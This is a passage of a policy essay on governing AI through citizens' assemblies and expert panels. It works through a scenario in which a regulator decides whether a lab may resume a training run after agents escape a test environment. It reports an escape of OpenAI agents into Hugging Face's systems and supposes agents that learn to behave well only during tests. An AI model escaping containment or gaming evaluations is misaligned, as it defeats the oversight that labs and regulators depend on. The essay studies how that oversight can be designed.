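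Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 models with people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. A model that summarises the world's opinions could therefore skew the summary towards its own values. She would publish regional differences instead of averaging them, and let people correct the model's draft in the second stage.

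The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and charities still cite. Such a declaration could shape AI law over decades, but a company deciding whether to train a model next month could ignore it.

### Lotteries inside companies

Other proposals would put randomly selected people close to a company's own decisions. Conti and Seele (2023), in *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, complain that some ethics boards are a façade and propose filling them through "qualified informed lotteries", which combine random selection with the deliberation of a citizens' assembly. How much a lottery limited a company's control over who sits on its board would depend on who set the qualifications, and stricter qualifications would make the board less representative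 of the public.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The dispute prompted Landemore and Tasioulas to argue, in *We need to democratize AI*, that internal politics made companies unfit to handle AI's risks alone and that governments were too slow. They wanted citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies accountable, and Landemore has supported adding one to OpenAI's board. An assembly could not have met, read the evidence and voted in the few days the dispute lasted. It could have been more useful beforehand, by choosing some of the directors or setting the grounds on which they could dismiss a chief executive.

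A commission that OpenAI convened made a milder version of this argument. Newsday reported that the commission thought AI "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern. It wanted a nonprofit to keep control and enable democratic participation, but OpenAI did not have to follow its advice.

### Separating the tasks

Panels would do very different things under these proposals. Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), an essay on an online forum, separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance.

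The first is setting norms, which includes deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally good at this, citing France's climate convention, which turned a long-term emissions target into policies while debating who should bear the burden. One Project's *How to Make AI* also proposes that citizens' assemblies set the rules for what AI may do.

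The second task is finding out why a system failed. Xiyue would leave this to specialists, because it is urgent, technical and may involve information that is dangerous to share. The third is responding to an emergency. Officials have to act at once, but an assembly could set limits on their power in advance. The fourth is reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly, which lets the people who set the norms check whether the institutions followed them.

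This division is more useful than a general argument over whether citizens or experts should govern AI. Its weakness is that facts and values are hard to separate. Engineers who report that a repair is "adequate" have already judged how much risk is acceptable. An assembly reviewing officials' conduct needs a technical account of what happened, which may come from those same officials. Someone therefore has to decide what information each body gives the other, and in what form.

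### Resuming a paused training run

The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* reports that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To see where those divisions would fall, suppose agents at another laboratory do something similar during a training run. The laboratory stops the run, repairs the environment, and six weeks later asks a national regulator for permission to resume.

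A panel should have no part in the first few hours, when delay could let the agents do more damage. But it could have helped to write the emergency rule a year earlier. The rule might let the regulator stop any run immediately for up to 14 days, and require it to publish a reason for any extension. Officials could then act quickly without gaining a permanent power to shut a company down.

The request to resume raises four questions: whether the repair works, how much remaining risk is acceptable, whether the laboratory is keeping its promises, and whether everyone behaved properly. The table compares three bodies on each question. The expert body has 10 specialists, the mirrored panel has 40 lay people, and the mixed body has 30 lay people and 10 specialists, all of whom can vote. The entries on acceptance are guesses based on experiments on other subjects.

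| Question and body | Competence | Independence | Speed | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts:** experts | High | Weak if the laboratory hires them | Days or weeks | High if independent |
| Mirrored panel | Low | Strong, except from its briefers | Months | Low |
| Mixed body | Uneven, as lay members can outvote specialists | Fairly strong | Weeks or months | Moderate |
| **Acceptable risk:** experts | No special claim on values | Many may share the industry's outlook | Weeks | Lower among people who distrust institutions |
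| Mirrored panel | Good after a fair briefing | Strong, except from its briefers | Months, but can decide in advance | Good if it advises and an elected body decides |
| Mixed body | Good | Specialists may dominate | Months, but can decide in advance | Possibly better |
| **Verification:** experts | High | Weak if the laboratory hires them | Continuous | High if independent |
| Mirrored panel | Low | Strong | Too slow | Low |
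| Mixed body | High if specialists inspect | Strong if lay members choose the inspectors | Continuous | High |
| **Later review:** experts | High on causes | Weak if they review colleagues | Weeks | Moderate |
| Mirrored panel | Good on conduct, with technical help | Strong | Months, which is acceptable | Good |
| Mixed body | Good on both | Fairly strong | Months, which is acceptable | Good |

Suppose evaluators run agents in the repaired environment 1,000 times and none escapes. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the escape rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. If the full training run involves 100,000 similar sessions, up to about 300 agents could escape. The calculation also assumes that agents behave the same way in the tests as in training. Specialists would be much more likely to notice both problems, and the public seems to prefer them for this kind of factual work.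 In the Facebook experiment, people trusted expert panels more than juries of users.

The lower the acceptable risk, the longer a laboratory has to test. To show that fewer than one session in 10,000 leads to an escape, evaluators need about 30,000 tests without one. At 10,000 tests a day, that takes three days. A limit of one in 100,000 takes 30 days, and one in a million takes 300. Specialists can work out these delays and estimate the damage an escape might do, but they have no special authority to decide whether avoiding that damage is worth a ten-month wait for, say, better medical software.

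A mirrored panel could make that choice if the experts described it in terms of delays and harms instead of asking members for a probability. The panel's limit would also fill a gap, because nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution but they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times. The panel should choose the limit before anyone knows which company it will affect, so that members have less reason to favour or punish a particular one. Parliament or the regulator could then adopt the limit as law, which would give it authority that the panel's resemblance to society can't provide alone.

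People in the climate and immigration experiments preferred panels on which officials or stakeholders sat with citizens, but a mixed body works badly if every member votes on every question. Suppose it has 30 lay members and ten specialists. If the lay members vote 19 to 11 against a looser limit and all ten specialists support it, the looser limit passes by 21 to 19, and the specialists have overruled the lay majority on a question of values. Now suppose a repair has failed, and nine specialists and ten lay members recognize this. If the other 20 lay members and the tenth specialist think the repair works, the body wrongly declares it safe by 21 to 19.

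A better design would let specialists vote on the facts and lay members vote on the limit, with each group able to question the other. Lay members might ask why nobody tested the agents for longer, and specialists could warn that a proposed limit can't be measured.

Throughout the run, someone must verify that the laboratory is using the repaired environment and hasn't moved the work elsewhere. Only people with technical access can do this, so the important question is who chooses them. The Tribune asks the same question about the evaluators whom Amodei promised to admit. A panel could approve a list of qualified inspectors and assign one team to each laboratory by lottery. Laboratories then couldn't pick the most lenient team, and inspectors would have less reason to please them in the hope of more work. The inspectors should be able to stop the run without waiting for the panel to meet.

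Six months later, another panel could review whether the laboratory reported the escape promptly, whether the regulator had good reasons for extending the pause, and whether anyone relaxed the limit under commercial pressure. By then the laboratory should have fixed the flaw, so the panel could see more of the evidence. The panel would need an investigator who had not worked on the original decision. None of its members should have helped set the limit, because they would then be judging their own rule.

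The hardest case would be a disagreement among the evaluators about the facts. Six might conclude that the repair meets the limit, and four that the agents had learned to behave well during tests. The lay panel couldn't settle that dispute, but it could have decided in advance what should happen when experts are split. It might have required the run to stay paused until at least eight of the ten agreed that the repair met the limit. A company would complain that this lets three cautious specialists veto a project worth billions, and the panel would have to decide whether to accept that before any such project was waiting.
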